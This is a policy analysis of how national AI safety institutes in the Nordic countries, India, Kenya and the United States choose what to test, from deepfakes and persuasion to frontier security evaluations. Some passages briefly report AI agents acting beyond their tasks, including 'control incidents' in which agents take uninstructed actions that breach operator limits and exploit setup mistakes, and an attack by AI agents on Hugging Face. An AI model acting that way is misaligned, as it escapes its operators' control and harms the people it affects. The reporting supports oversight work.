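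Detecting deepfakes tends to become harder as the software that makes them improves. The alternative is to record where a file came from, known as its provenance. A developer can build a hidden signal, or watermark, into everything its model produces, and a camera can attach a signed record to each photograph. A forger can avoid watermarks by using a model that does not add them, so a missing watermark is little evidence that a file is genuine. Evaluators have to test how often the software finds a watermark and how well the watermark survives cropping, compression and deliberate attempts to remove it.

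The Canadian and Australian governments published the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025), which sets out shared research on understanding and reducing these risks. Canada's security services had already evaluated widely available tools for spotting AI-made content on social media, in an intelligence assessment published by the Foreign Interference Commission, a public inquiry. The assessment also described Chinese, Iranian and Russian investment in machine learning in the context of online influence.

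### A shared Nordic mandate

In 2023, the Nordic prime ministers gave a joint mandate for work on AI disinformation. The case for sharing this work is strong in their region. Icelandic has fewer than half a million speakers, so a developer has little commercial reason to check whether its chatbot spreads false claims in Icelandic or whether its detector recognises a cloned Icelandic voice. A regional body could collect test material in all the Nordic languages and use the same methods for each. Araujo and colleagues' idea of a shared institute for smaller neighbouring countries suits this field better than most.

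The value of a mandate from heads of government depends on whether the countries also fund a permanent team of testers, as Britain did for persuasion.

### The objection from political neutrality

A health institute that finds a chatbot giving dangerous advice about chest pain offends the company, but rarely a political party. A body that tests political information is more likely to offend a party. Rand told AFP, in a report carried by Vanguard, that most of the claims made by the chatbots he studied were accurate, but that those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. He thought the models were probably copying patterns in their training data.

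If a government institute had published that finding two weeks before an election, while a left-leaning party was in power, opposition supporters would have seen a public body, with a head and budget chosen by their opponents, announce that their side's arguments were less true. Even if the finding were correct, publishing it would have been a government intervention in the campaign, and could have damaged the institute's reputation in other fields.

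Such a body could be biased without being dishonest. Somebody has to choose which claims to check and which party's chatbot to test first, and an honest team whose members mostly share the same politics could favour one side without noticing. A less scrupulous minister could ask for more tests of political opponents.

In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. Republicans accused the board of planning to police speech, and the department paused it within weeks and dissolved it that summer. The US government has since dropped misinformation from its AI priorities. An institute that specialised in information integrity could therefore lose its whole purpose after an election, whereas a general institute would lose one programme.

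### Testing persuasion without judging truth

One reply is that an institute can test what AI can do, and where content came from, without ruling on what is true. This works well for persuasion, because researchers can measure a ten-point change in opinion without deciding whether the change was for the better. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues included equal numbers of liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning positions among the statements they generated. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reused part of that set, choosing 27 statements that leaned Conservative, 23 that leaned Labour and ten that did neither. People can see the list and dispute how a statement was classified.

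The reply does not work for tests of accuracy, because they require someone to judge whether claims are true. The 2025 study's most useful finding, that models became less accurate as they became more persuasive, depended on judging hundreds of thousands of claims. An institute could reduce the problem by checking only matters with an official answer, such as polling hours or who is entitled to vote. Errors on these matters could stop people from voting, and parties would find it hard to dispute the correct answers. But the institute would have to leave out claims about whether immigration lowers wages, which are closer to what persuades people.

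Provenance is easier to defend, since whether a recording is AI-made does not depend on party. But knowing a message's origin may do little for the people who receive it. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels did not make policy messages less persuasive, even though most participants believed the labels. By contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that people were less persuaded when a notice told them beforehand that the chatbot was trying to change their mind. An institute could recommend such notices without taking a view on the chatbot's argument.

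### Independence and open methods

Another reply is to keep the testers at a distance from ministers. Canada comes closest, because the government funds research that academics carry out through CIFAR. Britain's institute is part of a government department, and France's answers to a secretariat under the prime minister. A body shared by several countries, as a Nordic one would be, also has some protection, since their governments usually belong to different parties and no single one could easily use it against political opponents.

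Independence from government makes foreign interference harder to study. Academics rarely see the classified evidence that links a network of fake accounts to another state, whereas Viginum's investigators work within the security apparatus. The best arrangement is probably for independent researchers to measure persuasion and test detectors, and for security agencies to trace foreign operations under a legal definition that keeps them away from domestic debate.

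Publishing methods also helps. Hackenburg and colleagues registered their 2025 experiments in advance and released their code, so anyone who suspects bias can rerun the analysis with other statements. This is much harder with Britain's cyber tests because some details have to stay secret. Openness protects against hidden changes to the analysis but does little to prevent bias in the choice of question. An institute could address that by letting parties propose statements for testing and by fixing its publication dates before an election campaign begins.

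Openness works least well for deepfakes. If an institute publishes its full set of test recordings and the details of its best detector, forgers can adjust their software until their fakes pass. The institute could instead publish error rates and let independent auditors examine the rest, but a party that distrusted the institute would then have to trust the auditors.

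## India and Kenya: agendas set by development priorities

India's government is funding three deepfake detectors through a programme that spends most of its money on domestic AI computing, models and start-ups. It announced a national AI safety institute in January 2025 but had not formally set it up by October 2026. Kenya, the international network's only African member, joined without an institute. Both countries depend mainly on AI models from abroad, so they may need to test for different things than the countries that build them.

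### The debate of 2024

In June 2024, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) argued for an Indian institute. India had signed the Bletchley Declaration and backed a ministerial statement at Seoul, but it was not one of the ten countries that agreed there to build a network of institutes. Mohanty and Bharadwaj, of the think tank Carnegie India, thought an institute would keep India in these discussions. They expected companies to welcome one, because a national testing capacity could prevent burdensome regulation.

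Three months later the think tank's director reported more divided opinions in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024). Supporters hoped an institute would give developing countries a say in global standards and supply the government with technical skills it lacked. Doubters in industry and government feared it would add another bureaucracy to a field already crowded with ministries. Some asked whether India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to.

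Chaudhuri proposed a body that need not be called an institute. It would sit in a leading university or a hub for social projects and offer laboratories, cheap computing power and open models adapted with Indian data to people working on uses such as agriculture, water and health. Ministries would still regulate. This sounds more like an innovation centre than a testing body. Chaudhuri explained how it would help someone build a chatbot for farmers, but not how anyone would detect bad advice from it.

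When the IT ministry consulted on the institute that autumn, it asked, among other things, how to develop "indigenous AI safety tools that are contextualised to India's unique challenges", which settled much of the agenda in advance. The charity Digital Empowerment Foundation argued in its reply, *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute’s Stakeholder Consultation* (2024), that the institute should worry most about bad decisions by AI systems whose training was limited or unknown. It wanted the ministries of labour, health and education to help run the institute, and a safety committee with an outside member to clear every AI tool before release.

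Few others wanted the institute to have that much power. The law firm Ikigai Law invited more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society to a discussion, and its paper *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025) records a consensus against giving the institute regulatory powers. Participants named healthcare, agriculture and education as priorities and warned against duplicating the work of existing ministries. Sahiba's *India's AI Safety Institute* (2024) proposed safety rules for applications in healthcare, finance and logistics because those industries were adopting AI quickly.

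All these proposals included healthcare, but nobody had compared how much harm faulty AI was likely to do in each sector. The choice of sectors followed where India hoped to use AI or already used it. Planned and current use is a reasonable first guide to where harm is likely, since unused tools do no harm, but it can mislead. A slow-growing use such as deciding who receives welfare payments could do more damage than a popular one such as tracking parcels.

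### A hub with 13 projects

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the country's AI safety institute at the end of January 2025. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the institute would follow a "hub and spoke" model, in which universities, companies and other partners join a central hub and take on projects. Its research would use Indian datasets and take account of the country's social and linguistic diversity.

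The projects come from the IndiaAI Mission, the government's five-year AI programme. The mission picked eight from more than 2,000 proposals in October 2024 (News On AIR, 2024) and five more from over 400 a year later (Press Information Bureau, *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection*, 2025). The table groups them by subject, using the 2025 release and the list in the government's written answer to parliament of December 2024.

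| Subject | Projects |
|---|---|
| Bias and fairness (4) | Artificial data to correct biased datasets; bias in healthcare systems; tools for assessing a model's fairness; gender bias in language models for agriculture |
| Deepfakes (3) | A general detection system; a tool for fake audio, video and signatures, built with a state forensic service; real-time detection of cloned voices |
| Privacy (3) | Making a trained model forget particular data; training methods that protect privacy; explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security |
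| Auditing and testing (3) | A toolkit for auditing algorithms with public participation; a risk and transparency framework for language models; a tool for attacking generative AI to find its weaknesses |

Only two of the 13 projects name a sector from the consultation's lists. The agricultural one, run by Digital Futures Lab and Karya, comes closest to a domain evaluation. The two organisations plan to publish a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for gender bias. They might, for example, ask a model about a failing crop twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and have agricultural experts compare the advice. No project has a language in its title, although linguistic diversity was one of the reasons Vaishnaw gave for having an Indian institute.

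*Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report to parliament by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, lists 204.6 million rupees over five years for "Safe & Trusted AI", about 0.2% of the mission's 104 billion. The mission has set aside about 34 times as much for developing applications. The five-year safety allocation is less than Britain's institute spends in a fortnight. If all of it went to the 13 projects, each would receive about 16 million rupees.

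A hub-and-spoke design suits a country with strong universities and little money for safety, because the researchers already have jobs and laboratories. But it needs a working hub. Even if all three teams building deepfake detectors succeed, a judge in Delhi would not know which detector to trust unless somebody ran all of them on the same recordings. Without shared tests, India would have a small version of the fragmentation that worries the international network.

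### What existed by late 2026

The government's documents are inconsistent about whether the institute exists. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), published that November, states that the mission "has instituted" it. In February 2026, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) described it as one of the bodies the guidelines recommended setting up. The ministry advertised for a director in May. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reports that in October the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said it would add projects after the institute was formally constituted.

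The mission also lacked a chief executive for a time. Hindustan Times' *India AI Mission gets new CEO* reported that the new chief executive, Saurabh Vijay, would also run the national identity authority.

Other recommendations moved faster. In April 2026 the ministry set up an AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate ministries, and a committee of experts to advise it, according to Mint's *AI governance* (2026). Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* reported that the group would direct money to selected uses that could show results within 12 to 18 months, with healthcare, agriculture and education among its priorities. That timetable favours applications over testing, because a minister can present a farming app after 18 months but cannot point to the bad harvests that testing prevented.

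The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 gave India a chance to present its approach to the world. It was the first summit in the series begun at Bletchley to be held in the Global South. About 300,000 people took part and more than 80 countries sent delegations, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Rai, 2026). Thirteen AI developers made voluntary commitments on trustworthy and inclusive use.

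ISAS, a South Asia research institute in Singapore, reported that discussions covered testing mechanisms and compatible standards, and that participants tried to treat safety and development as one subject. Companies and governments pledged more than $250 billion for infrastructure. Digital India's *Nationwide Momentum in Chip Design as India Prepares Workforce for AI Age* (2026) lists a session at which speakers from the Global South called for joint action on safety standards. The Indian institute seems to have had no test results of its own to present.

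Eight months later Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. Vatsa's own university leads one of the 13 projects and shares another. In the Hindustan Times article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, Chaudhuri mentioned work on Indian benchmarks but saw little use in them without an institution to run the tests.

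The institute's record consists of 13 research grants from its parent programme, eight of which were awarded before the institute was announced. This record does not yet show whether an agenda built on development priorities works, because nobody has carried one out.

### Why a country that imports AI might test differently

In September 2026, after safety researchers at American companies had warned publicly about catastrophic risks, ministry sources said India had no reason to pause its research. "We are not at the frontier end of it," they explained in Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They said India mainly aimed to build applications that work for its own people. Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) describes the country as heavily reliant on advanced models under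 foreign control.

A country that relies on foreign AI models can expect problems wherever they are used with people their developers did not have in mind. Nandi (2025), of the Observer Research Foundation in India, notes that language models built abroad have already produced biased output that does not fit Indian realities.

A general test can miss failures in particular languages. India's constitution recognises 22 languages. Suppose testers hold 300 conversations with a chatbot, spread evenly over all 22, and find no dangerous answers. The 95% upper confidence limit on the overall rate of dangerous answers is then about 1%. But each language accounts for only 13 or 14 conversations, so the limit for any one language is about 20%. To reach 1% in every language, the testers would need 6,600 conversations and people who could judge the answers in each language. A developer in California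 has little reason to pay for that, and the institute in London has other priorities.

Public services raise a different problem because the government is often the customer. The parliamentary report describes an app in the state of Assam that uses AI to record school attendance and has removed 400,000 "ghost students" from the rolls, saving money on school meals, uniforms and textbooks. The committee gives no error rate. If only 1% of those removed were real children, 4,000 pupils may have lost funding for their school meals. Testing a frontier model would not reveal these errors, so an evaluator would have to visit schools to check a sample of the deleted names.

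The institute would be poorly placed to do that. It belongs to the IT ministry, which also promotes AI and runs Bhashini, a programme for translating speech between Indian languages. A bad result for Bhashini would embarrass the institute's own minister. The government also presents safety mainly as a condition for adoption, arguing in the guidelines that without trust and safety measures, "societal and systemic risks" could hold back the uptake of AI. This is close to what Japan's working group calls "offensive safety", and it runs into the same difficulty when a test result is unwelcome to an official who wants to launch.

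Sector regulators could provide some distance. Press Information Bureau (2025) confirmed that they would keep enforcement and oversight within their legal mandates. The Reserve Bank of India received a report on responsible AI in finance from its own committee in August 2025, and the securities regulator has required market firms to report their use of AI since 2019. An institute that supplied these bodies with test sets in Indian languages would resemble the British arrangement, except that Indian conditions would determine what the tests covered.

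### Risks that cross borders

But hackers can attack a country whether or not it builds AI. India is badly exposed because it has over 900 million internet users and the world's largest biometric identity system. Shrivastava made this point himself in October when he called for proper guardrails. He cited Claude Mythos, the hacking-capable model that Britain tested, and an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

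The ministry's remark that India is not at the frontier makes sense as an answer to the question it was asked, which was about pausing research, but it does not settle what to test. Even so, a risk may reach India without that showing that India should do the testing.

Suppose, for illustration, that Britain's institute has a 90% chance of spotting a dangerous hacking ability in a new model and always shares what it finds. An equally good and fully independent Indian test would raise the chance that India hears about the danger by nine percentage points, to 99%. If nobody else is checking medical advice in, say, Odia, the first competent test of it would raise the chance of spotting a failure there from zero to 90%. On these figures, India should start by testing medical advice in Odia, unless the hacking risk is at least ten times as harmful.

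If the British results reach India only half the time, India's chance of hearing about the danger falls to 45%. Its own test would raise that to about 95%, a gain of 50 points instead of nine. The case for specialising therefore depends heavily on how reliably other countries share their findings. After the United States stopped its institute from publishing assessments and briefly kept new models from Britain's institute, an Indian official could not safely assume that British results would always arrive.

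The calculation overstates the value of an Indian test in one respect, because Britain tests many models before release and can warn the developer, whereas India has no comparable access. An Indian team would mostly be testing models that criminals could already use, though its findings could still help Indian banks and hospitals decide what to fix first.

Biological risk is a harder case for national testing because few people are qualified to run the experiments and much of the detail has to stay secret. An Indian evaluation of a model also would not stop a pathogen made abroad with that model from reaching India. Disease surveillance and hospital capacity, which are ordinary development priorities, would do more good.

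Chaudhuri's position has changed considerably since the 2024 proposal for a laboratory organised around uses. By 2026 Chaudhuri wanted a testing institute as important as the Atomic Energy Commission or the Indian space agency, able to examine both Indian and foreign frontier models. Chaudhuri argued that the company selling a military system that may inform decisions about the use of force should not be the only one to vet it, and that India would have little influence over global standards without evidence of its own.

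The difference between countries that build models and countries that use them is also becoming less clear. With government support, the Bengaluru company Sarvam has produced a model with 105 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and is working towards one with a trillion. In November 2026 it began selling access through its own service to open models from China and the United States, including DeepSeek and Kimi. Aryan (2026), in *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission*, quotes the IT ministry's top official saying that the government itself uses "some of these services". An Indian company that runs an open model decides which filters to add, so a British test of the original developer's product provides little information about the resulting service.

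India could therefore sensibly keep a small frontier team that can check foreign findings and turn them into warnings, and spend most of the money on languages and public services. The ministry has begun to adapt its regulation. Its sources said in September that companies must already report it as a cyber incident when an AI agent acts beyond its task, and that the ministry was tightening the rules. In December the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as a reason for delaying a consultation paper that Vaishnaw had promised in October, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

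### Kenya: a seat without an institute

Neither India nor Kenya was among the countries that agreed to the network in Seoul, but Kenya was a member when it launched that November. Evidently, a country could join without a body that could test models.

The Kenyan government holds the seat, and Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, has been its most visible figure in international AI talks. There is no sign that the government has since created an institute, or a public testing team under another name. Its main reported contribution to the network's technical work is to the multilingual joint tests, which included Kiswahili. This is a form of specialisation by language, and it costs little because Kenya can supply speakers who know when an answer in Kiswahili is wrong or insulting, without maintaining a laboratory that can measure AI models' hacking skill.

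An institute would also have work to do within Kenya. When the medical device regulator decided that Penda Health's AI Consult was outside the regulator's scope, an institute could have given the clinics and the health ministry an independent opinion before the tool reached thousands of patients.

Others may wrongly treat Kenya's presence as proof that the network represents Africa. Without evaluators, Kenya cannot test a model in Amharic or Hausa, or check a richer member's findings. It can still insist that the network's tests include African languages, which matters because most members would not think of it.

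### Sharing an institute

Araujo and colleagues suggest that neighbouring countries might share an institute, which would reduce the cost to each. If a minimal testing team cost $5 million a year, that would be a lot for one low-income government, but ten governments could pay $500,000 each. A group of countries would also have a better chance than Kenya alone of persuading a developer to provide early access.

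How much testing work countries in a region can share depends on the subject. Kiswahili is spoken across much of East Africa, so one set of test questions could serve several countries. Some medical questions could also be shared. In much of the region a fever should prompt a malaria test, which a chatbot trained mostly on American and European advice may fail to mention, and the same doctors could write questions to check for this in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. Welfare rules, election law and hospital referral systems differ between countries, so a regional team would have to write new questions for each one.

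Neither Africa nor Latin America seems to have a worked-out proposal for such an institute yet. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024 and would be a natural sponsor. Two languages would cover most of Latin America's population, but Brazil has instead announced a national institute for environmental uses. A regional body would also have to settle who hosts it, which languages come first and what happens when a member stops paying, and rich governments have struggled with easier versions of these questions.

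Another option is for one large country to serve smaller ones. Chaudhuri's 2024 proposal included places in India for technologists from Kenya and Nauru, and the 2026 article argues that India could set benchmarks for developing countries, whose languages and risks are poorly reflected in tests designed in London or San Francisco. At the February summit, India, Italy and Kenya launched a joint AI initiative, which might provide a channel for this.

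An Indian hub would be cheaper for its partners than building their own, and it could start sooner than a new treaty body. But India also wants to sell AI to these countries, so a Kenyan official reading an Indian evaluation of an Indian farming chatbot would have the same doubts that Indian officers have about a supplier's own tests. Publishing the test questions and letting Kenyan researchers rerun them would answer some of those doubts. India first needs a director and a working hub, because its institute cannot help Kenyan users until it can test models for Indian ones.

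## The United States: an agenda redrawn around competitiveness and security

The US AI Safety Institute began under President Joe Biden as part of the standards agency NIST, and its plans included detecting AI-made content. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which concentrates on national security and competition with China. CAISI does not specialise in a sector, but NIST has since set up two centres alongside it that do, one for manufacturing and one for critical infrastructure such as water and electricity.

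### How misinformation left the agenda

Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for guidance on labelling and detecting synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound and video made by AI. In 2024 NIST launched a consortium with about 200 industry partners to support the new institute, according to The National (2026). NIST's agreement with its partners covered tools for authenticating content, tracing its origin and labelling it as synthetic.

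The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and Donald Trump did so on taking office in January 2025. A month later, his administration included the institute in its plans for mass dismissals of probationary employees. Axios (2025) reported that most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was new. Fortune (2025) noted that the plan fitted poorly with the views of the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who at his confirmation hearing had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI.

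The institute survived, but in early March NIST sent the consortium's members a new agreement. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a Wired report, the agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected, removed the work on authenticating and labelling content, and asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". A month later Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, wrote that the directive raised questions about how Republican priorities might shape research at an agency that had long guarded its apolitical reputation.

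The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. NIST's 2024 companion guide on generative AI does cover information integrity, so the instruction may affect that guide more. NIST had already made a larger change in March, when it dropped a whole line of research from its agreements with outside partners.

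### Who still gets help with false content

Some government work on false content continued, but for a narrower set of users, including courts and intelligence analysts. For courts, the Action Plan recommends that NIST consider turning its deepfake evaluation programme, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark for forensic tools. Canadian researchers are working on a similar problem. One group in NIST's consortium studies misinformation as a fault in language models that could mislead intelligence analysts.

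The White House also wanted CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and for "Chinese Communist Party talking points", and to publish the results where appropriate. To interpret the results, CAISI would need to put the same questions to American models, since a model might repeat an official Chinese claim only because the claim is common online. Reporting how American models perform on political questions in general would then take little extra work. But the objection from political neutrality would be strongest if CAISI found that a popular American chatbot favoured one party.

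This agenda does little to help voters tell whether a recording of a candidate is genuine. CAISI's published task list also omits experiments like those Britain's institute has run on how far chatbots change people's political opinions.

### What CAISI does now

Lutnick announced the conversion on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation. The department gave CAISI six tasks:

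- Write security guidelines and help industry to develop voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.
- Assess what American and adversaries' AI can do, how widely people adopt foreign systems, and the state of international competition.
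- Look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and foreign influence in adversaries' AI.
- Develop test methods with other agencies, including the defence, energy and intelligence bodies.
- Represent American interests against "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure US "dominance" of international AI standards.

Some observers saw more continuity than change. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the core mission as continuing under a new name with bipartisan support. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, thought the administration had kept its commitment to AI standards but moved the emphasis from safety to secure innovation. He also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because CAISI was to hold innovators to national security standards without limiting them by those standards.

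CAISI's later work supports the case for continuity. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's directives. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's Mythos model helped to change the position of a government that had preferred to leave developers alone.

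That October, CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA published ten practices for handling AI agents that escape their operators' control. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident because the AI agent itself does the damage, by taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. If a hacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Loss of control was a central worry of the first safety institutes, and it fitted easily into an agenda without the word "safety".

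CAISI's sixth task is harder to reconcile with the rest, because the same body tests foreign models and promotes American industry abroad. It evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that June. Both evaluations may be accurate, but an official in Nairobi or Delhi choosing between Chinese and American models has reason to ask why CAISI picked those models and those tests. Joint evaluations with other countries' institutes would help answer that.

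CAISI has also taken on some work to promote AI adoption. According to NIST, it has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to help evaluate AI systems during procurement.

### The consortium returns with six task groups

NIST's consortium had grown to about 280 members, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public records of its meetings, goals or achievements. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members and announced six task groups, described in NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*.

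| Task group | Work |
|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Early drafts of standards for checking that a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Tools for NIST's programme on assessing the risks and impacts of AI |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | Gaps and open questions in the science of testing |
| BENGAL | Misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks on language models, for intelligence analysis |
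| Documentation cards | Standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Exchange of new measurement and evaluation methods; restarted from the earlier consortium |

Four of the groups work on methods useful in any field. BENGAL serves one type of user, and the last group covers a risk area. None is for a sector such as healthcare, although a hospital testing a chatbot could use the templates and the draft standards. Members can say very little in public about their work. NIST limits them to an approved description of the consortium and must clear their opinion articles before they publish them.

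### Review before release, under the NSA

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the review of powerful models before release. He had postponed a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it could weaken America's lead in AI, according to Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had set the requested access period at 90 days. The final order sets it at up to 30 days.

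*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets out how the review should work. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The NSA's director then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies and, if it does, can give the government access before they release it to other trusted partners. Developers and the government choose those partners together so that, for example, operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

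All of this is voluntary. The order requires the agencies to consult several officials, including NIST's director, but does not mention CAISI, which had signed its agreements with three developers four weeks earlier.

The NSA is a sensible choice for this job because it knows a great deal about attacks on computer networks, can use classified information, and doesn't depend on CAISI's $10 million a year. But the order defines a covered model by its hacking ability alone, so a model that was unusually good at helping someone design a pathogen but only average at hacking would fall outside the review. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements if the developer cooperated.

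The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they will keep the tests secret. A hospital or a foreign institute will probably learn less from this process than from a published evaluation.

### Two centres chosen for economic reasons

In a press release on 22 December 2025, NIST announced that it would spend $20 million on two AI Economic Security Centers. MITRE, a nonprofit organisation that runs research centres for the federal government, operates both. One works on manufacturing productivity and the other on protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Both are supposed to develop AI agents for their fields, encourage their use, and develop ways to evaluate the technology.

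The Action Plan had recommended something similar five months earlier. It proposed that NIST lead efforts in particular domains, "e.g., in healthcare, energy, and agriculture", to develop national standards and measure how much AI raises productivity in realistic tasks. Paul Dabbar, the deputy commerce secretary, gave economic reasons for choosing manufacturing, saying AI could make American manufacturers more competitive and attract investment.

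The $20 million equals two years of the allocation for CAISI, the body that tests frontier models. NIST also planned a separate institute for AI in manufacturing, with up to $70 million over five years. That would be at most $14 million a year, compared with CAISI's $10 million.

The purpose of an evaluation affects what it tests. Suppose a factory uses an AI agent to decide which machines need inspecting. Each month the agent cancels 300 inspections, saving an hour each time, but three of the cancelled inspections would have found a serious fault. If each missed fault stops production for 20 hours, the factory loses 60 hours and still comes out 240 hours ahead. A productivity study would correctly report a success. If one of those faults could injure a worker, a safety evaluator would want to know how often the agent misses that kind of fault, and might reject the agent based on the same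 records.

The infrastructure centre has a stronger safety purpose. According to CyberScoop, it will study how providers of water, electricity, internet and other essential services can keep running under AI-enabled threats. Britain's first evaluation of Mythos could not show how the model would perform against well-defended networks. Engineers working with water companies could test this by building a network with the defences that a real plant uses. That would be domain evaluation, even though the government classifies the work as economic security.

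In August 2026 NIST gave the two centres more work under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI for scientific discovery and economic growth. Neither centre seems to have published any test results so far.

Placing the centres beside CAISI lets its few specialists keep testing frontier models while MITRE recruits people who understand factories and power grids. MITRE also sits outside government, so its staff would not automatically lose their jobs if an administration closed the programme, though MITRE would lose the funding for their work. Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, describes the centres as non-regulatory bodies that build capacity. Neither centre could stop a factory or a water company from using a tool that failed its tests.

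### The argument from an elected mandate

The administration has a reasonable case for changing the agenda. Deciding how to split $10 million between biological weapons risks and deepfakes is partly a question of values. NIST's scientists know more than elected officials about how to run the tests, but they have no better claim to decide which harms matter most. The Republicans announced before the election that they would repeal Biden's order. If an institute could carry on with the previous government's priorities, voters would have little say over it.

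Supporters can add that the agenda still covers the most dangerous subjects. CAISI tests whether AI models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and more developers have agreed to those tests since the renaming. A government body can also easily do harm when it works on misinformation, so critics of NIST's earlier work could reasonably prefer that NIST stay out of that field.

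The future of security testing is less certain than CAISI's task list suggests. The list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's current web page, is nearly identical to the one from June 2025. The main difference is that "SI" has replaced "AI", because Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to say "Super Intelligence" where the law allows. But CAISI's leadership has changed repeatedly. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the government hired and fired a director within days in April. The next director resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has been filling in. Officials also recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

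Some people welcome closer ties to the president, which could bring CAISI more attention and money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice worries that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

The halt to CAISI's published assessments also weakens the argument from the electoral mandate, because voters can judge a government's priorities only if they can see some of the results. The election gave the administration good grounds for changing what CAISI tests, but much weaker grounds for withholding the findings from voters.

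### The argument from political fragility

The strongest lesson for specialisation is that governments can quickly drop a domain. NIST removed work on tracing and labelling synthetic content from its agreements within seven weeks of Trump's inauguration, and Britain's institute dropped its work on bias seven months after a change of government. Both institutes survived because they had other work, which a single-domain institute would not have.

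Rebuilding work in a domain takes much longer than stopping it. Suppose a team has collected fakes made with all 20 of the most popular deepfake tools, to check whether detectors recognise them. A new government then stops the work for four years, and half of the tools in use are replaced each year. By the end, the collection covers about one tool in sixteen (0.5⁴), or one or two of the 20 most popular. The next government could put synthetic content back on the agenda in a day, but it would have to rebuild nearly all of the collection and find people who knew how to use it.

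The new staff would also be on probation. Axios made this point about the US institute, but it applies to any new body. A specialist institute would therefore be easiest to dismantle in its first year or two, before it had achieved much.

How much a successor can recover depends partly on what the first team published, such as guides that anyone can still use. NIST's consortium did badly by this standard because it left no public record of its first two years and now restricts what members can say.

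On 25 June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Mondaq reported strong bipartisan support for all ten AI bills that the committee advanced that day. A law would make CAISI harder to abolish, but authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. A law that named only security tasks would also not bring back the work on synthetic content.

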